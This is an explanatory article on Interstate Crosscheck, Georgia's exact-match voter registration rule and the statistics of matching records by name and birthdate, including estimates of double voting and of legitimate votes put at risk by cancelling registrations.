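# Interstate Crosscheck, Georgia's exact-match rule and the risk of wrongful exclusion by automated eligibility checks

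## How voter rolls are checked against other databases

Between 2005 and 2019, US states used the Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck Program, known as Interstate Crosscheck, to compare their voter rolls and find people who appeared on more than one. The Kansas secretary of state, the state's chief election official, ran the program. Under Georgia's exact-match rule, the state compared the details on each new registration application with government records and held up the application if they disagreed. Both checks caught eligible voters, Crosscheck by matching records that belonged to different people and Georgia's rule by failing to match records that belonged to the same person. Governments have since used similar comparisons to check citizenship, welfare claims and identity documents.

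### Why the rolls go out of date

Every state except North Dakota requires citizens to register before they vote, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Best Practices*, a federal guide for election officials. Each state keeps its own roll, but local offices do much of the daily work. The Government Accountability Office's *Voter Registration* (2019) counted about 10,500 local election jurisdictions; the office audits federal programs for Congress. A typical record lists a voter's name, birthdate, home address, identifying number and the elections they have voted in, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Voter Registration Records and List Maintenance for Federal Elections*.

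A voter's address determines which contests appear on the ballot, so even a move across town can make a registration wrong. About 28.2 million people, 8.7% of the population, moved in 2022, and roughly one move in five crosses a state line, according to *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance*, a Bipartisan Policy Center report by Morse, Orey and Bautista (2025). Few of those people notify their old election office, and no law requires them to. Voters' own requests accounted for only 2.6% of removals between 2022 and 2024. In a 2008 survey, one voter in four wrongly believed that officials or the Postal Service would update the registration automatically. The best estimate Morse and colleagues found, based on 2012 survey data, is that about 10% of voters have a registration at an address where they no longer live.

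Officials have to use records that other agencies collect for other purposes to infer which voters have moved. Thirty-eight states use the Postal Service's list of change-of-address requests, but those requests contain no birthdate or Social Security number, and one form can cover a whole household. Many people also move without filing one. In Orange County, California, fewer than a quarter of the voters whom officials identified as having left had filed one. Driver's license records are better for moves within a state, though many motor vehicle departments still use computer systems from the 1960s and 1970s.

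Moves between states are even harder to detect, because two states' rolls usually have no number in common. Federal privacy law has historically limited election offices' collection of Social Security numbers, and each state issues its own license numbers. Both rolls list names and birthdates, so Crosscheck matched voters on those.

Election officials call updating the rolls when people move, die or lose eligibility "list maintenance". Cancelling a registration is a removal, and people who object to bulk removals call them purges. Outdated records mostly cause administrative problems, since officials use the rolls to decide how many ballots to print and how many poll workers to send to each location. They also make it possible for someone to vote in two states, though the MIT Election Lab, a research group on election administration, describes this as rare. Removing the wrong person harms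 the voter, who may learn of it only at the polling place.

### What federal law requires

The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 (NVRA) aimed to raise registration and keep the rolls accurate. It is called the "motor voter" law because it lets citizens register when they apply for a driver's license. License offices account for 37.7% of all applications in the latest figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Role in Voter Registration*. Section 8 of the act, now in title 52 of the U.S. Code, limits the grounds for removing voters from the rolls. A state may remove people who request it, have died or have moved out of the jurisdiction, and state law may add criminal conviction and mental incapacity as grounds. Failure to vote is not, by itself, a permitted ground.

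Counties follow a separate procedure for voters who may have moved. If a county learns from postal data that a voter seems to have left for another state, it must mail the voter a notice with a prepaid return card, unless the voter confirms the move in writing. If the card doesn't come back, the county may mark the voter inactive, but it can't remove the voter until after the second federal general election following the notice. A voter who turns up to vote in that time stays on the roll, perhaps after confirming an address. Federal general elections are held every two years, so the wait lasts about two years if the notice goes out just before an election and almost four if it goes out just after one.

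Morse and colleagues think the act's notice and waiting period are too slow when there is good evidence that a voter has moved. They also point out that these protections cover only voters whom officials believe to have moved, and that the act has no comparable procedure for voters whom a state suspects of not being citizens.

The NVRA also requires states to finish any program that systematically removes ineligible voters, meaning in bulk and without looking into each person's case, at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. Removals for death, conviction, incapacity or at the voter's request may continue. In September 2026, when the Supreme Court let states resume using a federal citizenship lookup, PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026) noted that most states were already too close to the November election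 for systematic removals.

The requirement that list maintenance be uniform and nondiscriminatory bears directly on Crosscheck. The Justice Department's *Voter Registration List Maintenance* (2024) listed matching "based solely on first name, last name, and date of birth" as a practice that may violate the act. The October 2026 revision, now the department's *NVRA List Maintenance Guidance* (2024), keeps the example but limits it to matching without further information about the individual voters.

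The Help America Vote Act of 2002 dealt with new applications. It required each state to keep a single computerized list with a unique number for every voter. Applicants must give a driver's license number or, if they have none, the last four digits of their Social Security number (SSN4). The state assigns a number to applicants who have neither. It checks license numbers against its motor vehicle records. According to the Social Security Administration's *Help America Vote Verification (HAVV) Transactions by State*, the SSN4 check, which runs through the agency's HAVV service, is only for applicants without a license.

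The act requires this comparison but gives states considerable freedom in how they match records and handle mismatches, which Georgia used to adopt its exact-match rule.

### Exact matching and its two errors

Matching records is easy when both databases hold the same reliable number for each person. Otherwise, software has to infer identity from a combination of fields. The National Academies' *Matching Records Across Databases*, an appendix to a report on state voter databases, describes the usual ways of comparing those fields. The strictest is exact matching, which counts two records as a match only if the chosen fields are identical, character by character. Under a rule that uses first name, last name and birthdate, "Ruth Adams, June 4, 1972" on one list matches "Ruth Adams, June 4, 1972" on another, but not "Ruth Adam, June 4, 1972". A dropped letter prevents a match just as a completely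 different name would.

A false match happens when the rule treats records of two different people as belonging to one. For example, one David Moore born on May 12, 1961 might vote in Topeka, Kansas, and another born on the same day might vote in Des Moines, Iowa. Every field the rule compares is the same, so the software reports one man with two registrations.

In a false non-match, the rule treats two records of the same person as belonging to different people, or as disagreeing. For example, someone named Katherine O'Neill might write her name with an apostrophe on a registration form, while the license office's computer stores it as "ONeill". Her birthdate and license number agree, but the records conflict under exact matching because the last names differ.

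Computer scientists usually call these errors false positives and false negatives. Those terms are misleading here because in Georgia a "negative" result, meaning no match, was the one that caused problems for the voter.

Looser rules include fuzzy matching, which tolerates small spelling differences, so "Smith" can match "Smoth". Others treat "Bill" and "William", or "Road" and "Rd", as equal. These rules miss fewer true matches but produce more false ones. Whether that protects voters depends on what officials do with a match.

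### When agreement counts against the voter, and when disagreement does

Crosscheck compared voter registrations across states, and a match suggested that a voter had moved away or might be voting twice. At first, according to the MIT Election Lab, the program required first name, middle name, last name and birthdate to match exactly. Under this rule, a voter such as David Moore of Topeka could be wrongly flagged if someone registered in another state had the same full name and birthdate. A misspelling in Katherine O'Neill's record would not put her at risk, because it would only prevent a match.

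Georgia compared applicants with records that should have confirmed their details, and a mismatch counted against them. Under this rule, Katherine O'Neill is the one at risk of wrongful exclusion. David Moore would have passed if the software had somehow linked his form to the other David Moore's file.

Loosening the matching rule therefore hurts voters under Crosscheck's design and helps them under Georgia's. A 2008 pilot by Oregon and Washington, which ran a Crosscheck-type search on about 5.5 million records, shows part of the effect. Requiring the full middle name produced 3,482 matches, and accepting a middle initial added 4,810 more. Many of the added matches may well have been people who had really moved, which is the reason to use a looser rule, but they rest on less evidence.

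Before the 2000 election, Florida matched its voter roll against a national list of felons. A match required only the same first four letters of the first name, 80% of the letters of the last name and an approximate birthdate. About 15% of the names removed from the roll should have stayed on, according to a newspaper article that the National Academies cite. In a later legal settlement, ChoicePoint, the firm that had done the matching, accepted a much stricter test that required the full Social Security number, first, middle and last name, suffix, race, gender and birthdate to agree. A field with data in one record and a blank in the other generally counted as a disagreement.

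Requiring more fields to match exactly, including the middle name, was a sensible protection for people at risk of being mistaken for felons. Applied to new applicants in Georgia, the same test would stop anybody who gave a middle name on one form and left it off another. Each extra field helps distinguish a voter with a common name, such as David Moore, from other people, but also adds a chance that an applicant such as Katherine O'Neill will fail to match her own record. A check can therefore be "strict" or "exact" without being careful with voters. Exact matching doesn't protect voters in Crosscheck either if strangers can share the same details in the fields it compares.

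Loose matching can cause errors in Georgia's system too, because an applicant can pass by matching someone else's record. The National Academies describe how many false matches and missed matches to tolerate as a policy choice.

### A flag, a decision and a lost vote

A database check flags people who may be ineligible. An official then decides whether to remove the voter, refuse the application or leave things as they are. A vote is lost only if an eligible person tries to vote and cannot, or gives up. People arguing about voter rolls often confuse the numbers of flags, decisions and lost votes.

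Crosscheck compared the rolls and sent each state a list of possible duplicates. It removed nobody itself, and the states decided what to do with the lists. Georgia's rule put applications with a mismatch into pending status, meaning that the state held them for a limited time, but it did not cancel registrations. An application could lapse if nobody resolved the mismatch in that time.

Even when a match correctly identifies one person, it may not show which state that person lives in. Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee compared rolls in 2006, in a project separate from Crosscheck, and all three held full Social Security numbers. Kentucky then removed 8,105 voters who also had registrations in one of the other two states. A month later, 259 of them came to vote in the Kentucky primary. With full Social Security numbers, mistaken identity probably explains few of these cases. A person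 who registers in Tennessee and then moves back to Kentucky without updating either registration has the same records as one who stays in Tennessee. The MIT Election Lab gives the error rate as 10%, which must use a different base, since 259 is about 3% of 8,105. Either figure could be too low, because eligible voters who skipped that primary would not be counted. A court ordered Kentucky to restore all the removed voters.

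Oregon and Washington handled their matches more cautiously. They wrote to 1,312 of the matched voters, in counties along their shared border, and asked whether they wanted to cancel the old registration. Based on the replies, Oregon removed 379 people and Washington removed 352. Both states left the record alone if nobody answered. In contrast, Louisiana, which ran its own comparison with several states and cities in 2007, told matched voters that they had to act to avoid removal.

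Federal law lets people cast a provisional ballot if their names are missing from the voter list or an official challenges their eligibility, as long as they declare in writing that they are registered and eligible. Election officials then check the claim and count the vote if they find the person eligible under state law. If the state removed a voter by mistake, the ballot counts only if officials discover the mistake in time. Provisional ballots do not help people who stay home because they took an official letter to mean that they could no longer vote.

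## How often different people share a name and birthdate: the probability

Crosscheck's matching relied on the fact that two people picked at random are unlikely to share a name and birthdate. But comparing whole voter rolls involves so many pairs of people that some will share both by coincidence.

### Counting the coincidences

Take two men named David Moore, both born in 1961. If every day of the year is equally likely, the second has a 1 in 365 chance of sharing the first one's birthday. Now take n people with the same name and birth year. Each of them forms a pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of different pairs is n(n − 1)/2. Since each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of agreeing, the expected number of coincidental matches is:

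n(n − 1)/2 ÷ 365

For 500 people, that makes 124,750 pairs and about 342 matches, all false. This seems too high because people tend to think about the chance that someone shares their own birthday, while the formula counts every possible pair. Because every pair counts, a shared birthday is more likely than not in a group of only 23 people, who form 253 pairs. The number of matches also grows much faster than the group. Fifty people with the same name and birth year produce only three or four matches, about a hundredth as many as 500 people do.

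When two states compare their rolls, each pair has one person from each list. If 200 people with the same name and birth year live in one state and 300 in another, there are 200 × 300 = 60,000 pairs and about 164 coincidental matches. Because some people match more than one stranger, those matches would involve about 112 of the 200 people in the first state. Adding a third state with another 300 such people would raise the expected number of matches between states from 164 to about 575.

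Few names have 500 holders born in one year, but many are common enough for coincidental matches to add up. "John Smith" appears 30,000 to 60,000 times in national lists, according to the National Academies, or 1.5 to 3 times for each possible birthdate. *Pence's voter fraud commission will almost certainly 'find' thousands of duplicate registrations* (Pettigrew and Komisarchik, 2017) reports 12,553 registered voters named Maria Rodriguez, only the 17th most common name in its file. If those voters were spread evenly over the birth years from 1918 to 1999, there would be about 153 per year, and the formula gives about 2,600 coincidental matches among them.

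Pettigrew and Komisarchik also tested how much each part of the birthdate helps. They built a file of more than 150 million voters in which no two records shared both a name and a full birthdate, so it contained no duplicates. Then they removed parts of the birthdate and compared the file with itself. Using name, birth month and birth year, 13.6% of voters matched at least one other person. Using name and birth year, 36.2% did, and using name and decade of birth, 58.6% did. Matching on name and birth year alone made it appear that Vice President Mike Pence had cast seven ballots in six states in 2016.

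Pence was then leading a federal commission that had asked states for their voter data, and some states would provide only partial birthdates. The test is a good warning about matching on partial birthdates, but it can't be used to estimate an error rate for Crosscheck, which had full birthdates, because the file left out the coincidental matches that Crosscheck's rule would have flagged.

### Why the simple formula gives too low a number

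Birthdays do not fall evenly over the year. If a fraction p of the people with some name have their birthday on a particular day, the chance that two of them both have it on that day is p². Adding up p² for every day of the year gives the chance that they share a birthday. The total is 1/365 when all days are equally common and larger otherwise.

*One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) measured how unevenly birthdays are distributed in a national file of people who voted in 2012. Voters were more likely to have been born in autumn than in other seasons, and on weekdays than at weekends. People named June were often born in June, and people named Josefina were often born on March 19, their name day. If half of all Junes had birthdays in June and the other half were spread evenly over the rest of the year, two Junes born in the same year would share a birthday about 1 time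 in 110.

Naming fashions matter more than season of birth because they determine how many people with the same name were born in the same year. Suppose 1,000 voters share a name. If their birth years are spread evenly over five decades, the formula gives about 26 coincidental matches. If they were all born in one decade, it gives about 136.

Gaps in the records add more matches, because officials sometimes enter the first of the month when they don't know a voter's day of birth. Goel and colleagues found that 14% of the 2012 vote records had a first-of-the-month birthday, though twelve days out of 365 should account for only about 3%. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025), which used a file of 214 million voters, found the same clustering and another peak on January 1. *Cross-State Strategic Voting* (Dahl, Engelberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that 27 states lack the day of birth for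 a substantial number of voters.

With 14% of birthdays on those twelve dates and the rest spread evenly, the chance that two people match rises from 1 in 365 to about 1 in 268. The 500 people in the first example would then produce about 465 matches instead of 342. The effect is far larger where placeholder birthdates are common. If two states recorded every birthday as the first of the month, two David Moores born in 1961 would have a 1 in 12 chance of matching.

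The national file contained about three million pairs of 2012 vote records with the same name and birthdate. Goel and colleagues dropped all records with first-of-the-month birthdates, along with seven states whose records had other signs of error. That removed less than a fifth of the records but about three-quarters of the pairs, leaving 763,133.

### The New Jersey estimate

The political scientist Michael McDonald and the law professor Justin Levitt used this kind of calculation to estimate double voting in *Seeing Double Voting* (2008). In the records of who voted in New Jersey in the 2004 presidential election, they found 884 pairs with the same first name, last name and birthdate. To estimate how many pairs would match by chance, they ran a simulation that gave each vote record a random birthdate, drawing the year from the actual ages of voters and treating all days within a year as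 equally likely. Subtracting the chance matches left an estimated 300 to 500 people who had voted twice, with 95% confidence, which implies that coincidence accounted for roughly half of the 884 pairs. If New Jersey was typical, more than 10,000 people nationwide voted twice within one state in 2004.

The simulation's weakness was that it assigned birth years at random, regardless of the voter's name. A simulated Jennifer was as likely as anyone else to have been born in the 1920s, when few parents chose that name. Spreading the Jennifers over too many years produces too few coincidental matches, so the method counts some real coincidences as double votes.

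Goel and colleagues applied the New Jersey method to their cleaned 2012 records and got about 200,000 double votes, roughly ten times the result of their own method. Most of the gap came from names going in and out of fashion, and the rest from uneven birthdays within the year. The tenfold ratio comes from national data on a different election, so it doesn't give the right number for New Jersey, but it does make 300 to 500 look much too high. McDonald and Levitt had warned that uneven birthdays could inflate their estimate, as could clerks who marked the wrong person as having voted.

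Any estimate of this kind is fragile, because it subtracts one very large number from another. Mechanism Design for Social Good's *Civic Participation II* (2018), a reading group's notes on a talk by Goel, follows the correction step by step:

- The cleaned file had about 800,000 matching pairs.
- Subtracting the coincidences expected if birthdays fall evenly within each year left about 29,000 possible double votes.
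- Allowing for fewer births at weekends reduced that to about 26,000.
- Allowing for the seasons in which parents choose particular names reduced it to about 21,000.

The last two steps raised the expected number of coincidences by only about 1%, but they removed about a quarter of the apparent double votes. The remaining 21,000, scaled up to all voters, come to about one vote in 4,000, without allowing for clerks' mistakes.

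### Why an accurate check can be mostly wrong

The base rate is the share of people checked who are ineligible. Suppose a state checks a million records, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, belong to ineligible people, and the check is right for 99% of ineligible people and 99% of eligible ones. It flags 990 ineligible people and misses 10, but it also flags 1% of the 999,000 eligible voters, or 9,990 people. Only about 9% of the people flagged are ineligible.

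The base rate depends on what officials are trying to find. Dahl and colleagues estimate that 3.1% of US voters were registered in two states in October 2020. They put double voting in that year's election at no more than 0.034% of registrations. The table shows the results of the same hypothetical check on a million records in each case.

| What the check is meant to find | Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
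|---|---|---|---|---|
| People registered in two states | 3.1% | 30,690 | 9,690 | 76% |
| Ineligible people in the example above | 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| People who voted twice (upper limit) | 0.034% | 337 | 9,997 | 3% |

A list that is useful for finding outdated registrations can be nearly worthless as evidence of fraud, because being registered in two states usually means only that somebody moved.

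A single error rate for the whole list is also misleading, because matches on common names are more likely to be false. If 3.1% of the 500 people in the first example were on two rolls, about 15 of more than 350 matches would be real duplicates, or about 4%. At the same rate, about 85% of the expected matches would be real for a name with only five holders born that year.

When a name appears exactly twice on the country's voter rolls, a matching birthdate is very strong evidence that both registrations belong to one person. Dahl and colleagues looked at pairs of such registrations from different states with the same birth year. The birthdays matched in 87.5% of the pairs. Two strangers' birthdays would match only 1 time in 353, since the study excluded the twelve first-of-the-month dates. Almost all the matches must therefore come from people registered twice. The percentage falls steeply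 for more common names.

The National Academies recommend that matching software account for how common a name is, and note that states can easily calculate this from their own voter or driver's license files.

### What another field adds

Comparing more information, such as the SSN4, also reduces coincidental matches. There are 10,000 possible SSN4s, so two different people with the same name and birthdate have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing one. The expected number of coincidental matches among 500 namesakes therefore falls from 342 to 0.03, or one false match in about 29 groups of that size. Records with different SSN4s belong to different people unless somebody mistyped a digit.

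The SSN4 works this well only when combined with a name. The National Academies count roughly 25,000 plausible birthdates, which makes 250 million possible combinations of birthdate and SSN4. The US population was about 300 million at the time, so each combination would fit slightly more than one person on average.

Even a full Social Security number isn't a perfect identifier. The Social Security Administration has occasionally given the same number to two people, and thieves use other people's numbers. The number also has no check digit, an extra digit calculated from the others that lets a computer detect typing mistakes. The larger problem for states is that the information is often missing. In about 65% of the pairs that Crosscheck sent Iowa in 2012, at least one record had no SSN4.

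Middle names can rule out many false matches. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, describes in its *Investigator's Guide to "Voter Fraud"* 22 pairs of New Hampshire voters flagged for possible double voting because their first and last names matched. The two voters in each pair had different middle names. In New Jersey in 2005, people making similar allegations treated James A. Smith and James G. Smith as one man, and did the same with J. T. Kearns and J. T. Kearns Jr.

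A phone number distinguishes people even better. Dahl and colleagues matched voters in different states on name, gender, birth month and year, and cell phone number, and calculated that two different people would agree on all of these less than 0.001% of the time. A commercial data company had added the phone numbers to the voter records.

Matching on an extra field, such as home address, doesn't help if the records are wrong. Two voters with the same name, birthdate and address should almost always be one person. Yet Goel and colleagues found a significant number of such pairs in seven states, including Mississippi, and many had different suffixes, such as "Jr." and "Sr." They suspect these were fathers and sons whose records wrongly showed the same birthdate. In that case, the addresses matched only because father and son lived together.

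Added fields also produce more false non-matches, the error that put Katherine O'Neill at risk. Schnell and Weiand (2026), in *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, simulated this problem for Germany's plan to replace its census with linked government registers. They created an artificial population of 80 million, introduced errors and outdated details, and linked the records using fields such as name, birthdate, sex and place of birth. In some plausible scenarios, the linkage missed 500,000 to a million true matches for each register.

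### From coincidental matches to lost votes

These calculations predict how many matches are coincidences, but not which ones. McDonald and Levitt could estimate that roughly half of New Jersey's 884 pairs were different people, but they couldn't tell whether any particular pair was. Officials who want to act on a match need other evidence of whether both records belong to the same person, such as a signature, an old address or a reply from the voter.

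Probability also can't show how many flagged people lose a vote. In the two-state example, about 112 of the first state's 200 voters matched a stranger, but none of them need lose a vote if the state leaves unanswered matches alone, as Oregon and Washington did. Counting lost votes requires records of what states did with their lists and whether the people on them voted.

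## What linked voting records show about Crosscheck's matches

Goel and colleagues first estimated how many people nationwide voted twice in 2012. They then used a list that Crosscheck had sent to Iowa, and looked up which people on it had voted, to work out how many legitimate votes states would put at risk by cancelling registrations to prevent those double votes.

### Double votes and clerks' mistakes

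The national file held 126 million vote records (registrations marked as used in the 2012 election), and 104 million remained after cleaning. Goel and colleagues estimated that 21,724 of the 763,133 matching pairs in the cleaned file, about 1 in 35, came from one person voting twice.

Cleaning had removed 19.3% of all votes. A double vote shows up in the cleaned file only if both of its records remain, which has a probability of 0.807 × 0.807, or about 65%. Dividing 21,724 by 65% gives about 33,000 double voters among 129 million, the source of the 1 in 4,000 figure. This estimate assumes that people in the dropped records voted twice at the same rate as everyone else, and it misses anyone who registered under a false name.

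It also assumes that the file records every vote correctly. In 2016, a television station reported that Charles Jeter, a North Carolina state representative, had voted in two states in 2004. Jeter had voted only in North Carolina. His mother had voted in South Carolina, where he grew up, and a poll manager's mistake led her to sign the poll book next to his old registration instead of her own.

A clerk who wrongly marks a registration as having voted creates a false double vote only if the voter has a second registration. Goel and colleagues estimated that about 1.6 million voters in the cleaned file had one. If clerks wrongly marked 1.3% of those second registrations as having voted, they would create about 20,800 false double votes, nearly all of the 21,724 estimated.

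To find out whether an error rate that high was plausible, Goel and colleagues audited Philadelphia's records of the 2010 midterm election. Voters there sign a printed poll book, and staff later scan a bar code next to each signature to update the electronic file. Auditors compared the two in 47 randomly chosen precincts. According to the January 2017 working paper, 144 people whom the electronic file marked as voting had not signed the poll book, and another 29 were not listed in it. Together they made up about 1% of the registrations with no vote in the poll book. If clerks everywhere made mistakes at that rate, the national estimate would fall to about 10,000 double votes, or 1 in 13,000.

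Some of the 173 people probably did vote. More than 60% of confirmed 2010 voters had also voted in 2006, against 19% of those who did not vote in 2010. Among those with a missing signature the figure was 45%, which suggests that some had voted and others were wrongly marked as having voted. But the audit could not detect mistakes in the poll book, such as the one involving Jeter's mother. In Virginia in 2014, 105 people had to cast provisional ballots because the poll book wrongly showed that they had already voted.

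Philadelphia isn't a national sample, and the researchers chose it partly because it was convenient. Error rates should be lower in places with electronic poll books and higher where staff type in the names by hand. The audit shows that clerical error could account for much of the apparent double voting, but the true national rate is unknown.

### The list that Crosscheck sent to Iowa

In 2012, Crosscheck compared more than 45 million registrations from 15 states and reported about 1.4 million "potential duplicate voters". Goel and colleagues asked every participating state for its list of matches. Only Iowa could supply one with information about the last four digits of voters' Social Security numbers. For privacy, Iowa removed the digits and showed only whether each registration's were known and whether the two sets matched.

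The list had 100,140 pairs, each an Iowa registration and one from another state with the same first name, last name and birthdate. The last four digits of both Social Security numbers were known in 34,900 pairs, and they matched in 25,987 of those, or 74%. Only about one of those matches should be a coincidence, and the rest were people registered in two states.

The researchers then linked the pairs to the national voter file to see who had voted in November 2012.

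| Registrations with a recorded vote in 2012 | Same SSN4 (one person) | Different SSN4s (two people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the one with the earlier registration date | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the one with the later date, or date unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| All checkable pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |

By 2014 Crosscheck had grown to 28 states, but Iowa's list that year looked much the same. The last four digits of the Social Security numbers matched in 70% of the pairs that could be checked, and nine of those matching pairs had two votes.

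### Where "99% inaccurate" comes from

In 1,483 of the checkable pairs from 2012, both registrations had a recorded vote, and the SSN4s differed in 1,476 of these, or 99.5%. News reports applied this figure to Crosscheck as a whole. Slashdot's *Indiana Is Purging Voters Using Software That's 99 Percent Inaccurate, Lawsuit Alleges* relayed a 2017 Daily Beast story, and Smith (2020), in *Voter Fraud Myth Persists Despite Constant Failure to Prove Claims*, wrote that the program gave false positives more than 99% of the time.

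About a quarter of all the checkable pairs were two different people whom Crosscheck had wrongly matched. The 99.5% figure is much higher because it covers only pairs with two votes, which include hardly any true duplicates. Two strangers who share a name and birthdate will often each vote in their own state, and both voted in 17% of the pairs with different SSN4s. Someone registered in two states normally votes once or not at all, and only 0.03% of the pairs with matching SSN4s had two votes.

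The 99.5% figure is correct for one use of the list. An official who treated an apparent double vote on Iowa's list as evidence of a crime would have accused an innocent person about 199 times out of 200. In 2014 the political commentator Dick Morris went much further, citing Crosscheck to support a claim that probably more than a million people had voted twice in 2012.

The 2017 working paper may have encouraged the misreading. In it, Goel and colleagues classed only 10% of Iowa's pairs as likely to be one person and 60% as unlikely, and concluded that most Crosscheck matches were not double registrations. They treated any inconsistency in middle names as a sign of two people, even when the SSN4s agreed. That put 9,726 pairs with the same SSN4 in the "unlikely" group, although fewer than one would be expected by chance. Nearly all of these must have been false non-matches, in which one person's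 middle name appeared differently in two states' records. The published paper relies on the SSN4 and reports that about three-quarters of the flagged pairs were real duplicates.

### Cancelling the wrong registration

Even when a match is correct, officials must still decide which of the two registrations is out of date. Crosscheck's participation guide recommended cancelling the one with the earlier registration date if the last four Social Security digits matched and the middle names were consistent. Indiana largely wrote the earlier-date rule into law. The reasoning is that people register again after they move, so the newer registration should be the current one.

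However, some states record the date a voter first registered, while others record the date the entry was last changed. Suppose a woman registers in Kansas in 2012, moves to Iowa and votes there in 2014, then returns to Kansas in 2016. If Kansas reactivates her old registration and keeps its 2012 date, her current registration looks older than the abandoned one in Iowa. Under the earlier-date rule, Kansas would cancel the registration she needs. Knowing her SSN4 would not prevent this, because it confirms only that both records are hers.

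Of the 25,987 true duplicates on Iowa's list, 11,972 had exactly one vote, and in 2,542 of those, or 21%, the vote was on the earlier registration. In those cases, the earlier-date rule would have cancelled the registration that the voter was using.

Goel and colleagues used the same numbers to estimate what would have happened if the states had cancelled the earlier registration in all 25,987 pairs before the 2012 election. The states would have prevented seven double votes and cancelled the registrations that 2,542 people used to cast their only vote. Dividing 2,542 by 7 gives 363, which the paper reports as more than 300 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote prevented. The corresponding figures for the 2014 list are 2,018 and 9, a ratio of 224. The working paper's ratio was about 200 (585 to 3) because it counted only pairs whose middle names also agreed and left out states with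 unreliable birthdates.

All these ratios assume that officials know the SSN4s match. If they ignore the SSN4, or don't have it, the pairs in the table's last column look just like the others. Cancelling the earlier registration in every pair would then affect three groups:

- the 2,542 people with two registrations who voted on the earlier one
- 1,678 people who voted while the stranger they matched did not
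- 1,476 people who voted in pairs where the stranger also voted

That would put 5,696 legitimate votes at risk while still preventing only seven double votes, a ratio of about 814 to 1. More than half of those voters would have no second registration and would lose their only one just because someone in another state had the same name and birthdate. In the 2014 data, the ratio is 916 to 1. If the pairs with an unknown SSN4 resembled the ones that could be checked, applying the rule to Iowa's whole 2012 list would have put about 16,300 votes at risk to stop about 20 double votes.

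### How far the Iowa figures can be trusted

The 2,542 people did vote, so Iowa's list can't show that anybody lost a vote. Goel and colleagues call these votes "impeded" because the cancellation is hypothetical, and they note that some people would have noticed the problem and fixed it before Election Day. Others might have been able to cast a provisional ballot at the polls. A few may not have been entitled to vote where they did, since somebody who has moved away can still vote in their old state. The published paper therefore describes the votes only as "seemingly legitimate".

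The ratio's denominator is only seven. Chance could easily have made it four or twelve, which would have changed the ratio to about 640 or 210. The list also comes from only one state, Iowa. Double voting might be more common there than elsewhere because any voter can ask for an absentee ballot, or less common because states that join Crosscheck may do more to prevent it. Goel and colleagues' method estimated that 1 in 35 pairs of matching vote records nationally were double votes. Applied to the Crosscheck states, it predicted about 1 in 150, close to the 1 in 200 found using SSN4s.

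They therefore recalculated the ratio as if Iowa's list had contained five to ten times as many double votes, and it was still between about 36 and 73 to 1. A harsher test is to apply the national rate, at which apparent double votes equalled about 1.4% of the number of voters with an extra registration in another state. Iowa's list would then have had about 160 double votes, and the ratio would have been about 16 to 1. This test counts every clerical error as a real double vote, so it is close to the worst case for the argument against cancelling registrations.

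Iowa's results are also hard to reconcile with the Philadelphia audit. If clerks in Iowa and its partner states had wrongly recorded votes for 1% of unused registrations, the 11,972 people with one vote and a spare registration would have produced about 120 false double votes, but the list has only seven pairs with two votes. Clerks there may have been more careful. Some states may also have removed the old registrations before the data company compiled its voter file, leaving clerks nothing to mark. Philadelphia's error rate probably doesn't apply everywhere, so clerical error is a plausible but unproven explanation for the national figure.

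A larger gap is that at least one SSN4 was unknown in 65% of pairs. Crosscheck had no usable SSN4 information for Michigan, Missouri and Arizona, which supplied more than a quarter of Iowa's matches. The working paper's tables allow a rough check of these pairs, because two different people both vote far more often than one person votes twice. Among the 64,092 pairs from states with reliable birthdates, both registrations had votes in 18% of the pairs with different SSN4s, 0.03% of those with the same SSN4 and 2.7% of those with an unknown one. If the unknown pairs were a simple mixture of the other two kinds, about 15% of them would be two different people, compared with 19% of the pairs in the same group with both SSN4s known. The unknown pairs may therefore have been no worse than the rest, provided that people without a recorded SSN4 voted about as often as people with one. Officials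 still had no way to tell which of the unknown pairs were two different people.

### The case that double voting is a larger problem

The Government Accountability Institute, a research group unconnected with the federal Government Accountability Office, looked for double votes in the 2016 election and published its results in 2017 as *America the Vulnerable*. It found 8,471 "highly likely" duplicate votes in voter data from 21 states, 7,271 of them in two different states and 1,200 within one state. It estimated that data from all 50 states would show at least 45,000.

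The analysts' matching was much better than Crosscheck's. According to a HuffPost report excerpted on Election Law Blog, they compared names, birthdates and the first five digits of Social Security numbers, which they got from commercial databases. This is a strong test, although those five digits are less distinctive than they seem. Until 2011, the first three depended on where people applied for their number and the next two followed a set sequence, so people born on the same day in the same state were more likely than others to share all five. A database could also have confused two people with the same name and listed the same number for both.

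The estimate of 45,000 is extrapolated from 21 states, which make up 210 of the 1,225 possible pairs of states, or the 17% coverage that the institute reported. Scaling the 7,271 cross-state cases from 210 pairs to 1,225 gives about 42,400, and scaling the 1,200 in-state cases from 21 states to 50 gives about 2,900. These add up to roughly 45,000, so the institute seems to have treated every pair of states as equally likely to produce double votes. But the Heritage Foundation's *As Evidence of Election Fraud Emerges, the Media Wants to Keep You* reports that 2,200 of the duplicate voters cast a ballot in Florida alone. The missing states could therefore have many more cases than the estimate implies, or many fewer.

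Even so, 45,000 isn't far from the national estimate for 2012. The political scientist Paul Gronke, in the Early Voting Information Center's *voter fraud report for presidential commission rife with errors and inaccuracies*, compared the 45,000 with 139 million votes. That is 0.032%, or about 1 in 3,100, though Gronke mistakenly called it three thousandths of a percent. Goel and colleagues estimated 1 in 4,000 before allowing for clerical error. They disagree with the institute mainly about whether every vote recorded in the file was cast. The institute's database consultant accepted that polling-place mistakes could produce false positives. Michael McDonald, who had made the New Jersey estimate, pointed out that neither election officials nor police had confirmed any of the cases.

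The institute found that the matches included about 200 couples in which both spouses appeared to have voted in two states, which is difficult to explain as random error. If clerks made independent mistakes 1% of the time, mistakes would affect both spouses only 1 time in 10,000. Couples who share a surname often appear close together in a poll book, so one slip might affect both, but some of the 200 couples probably did vote twice.

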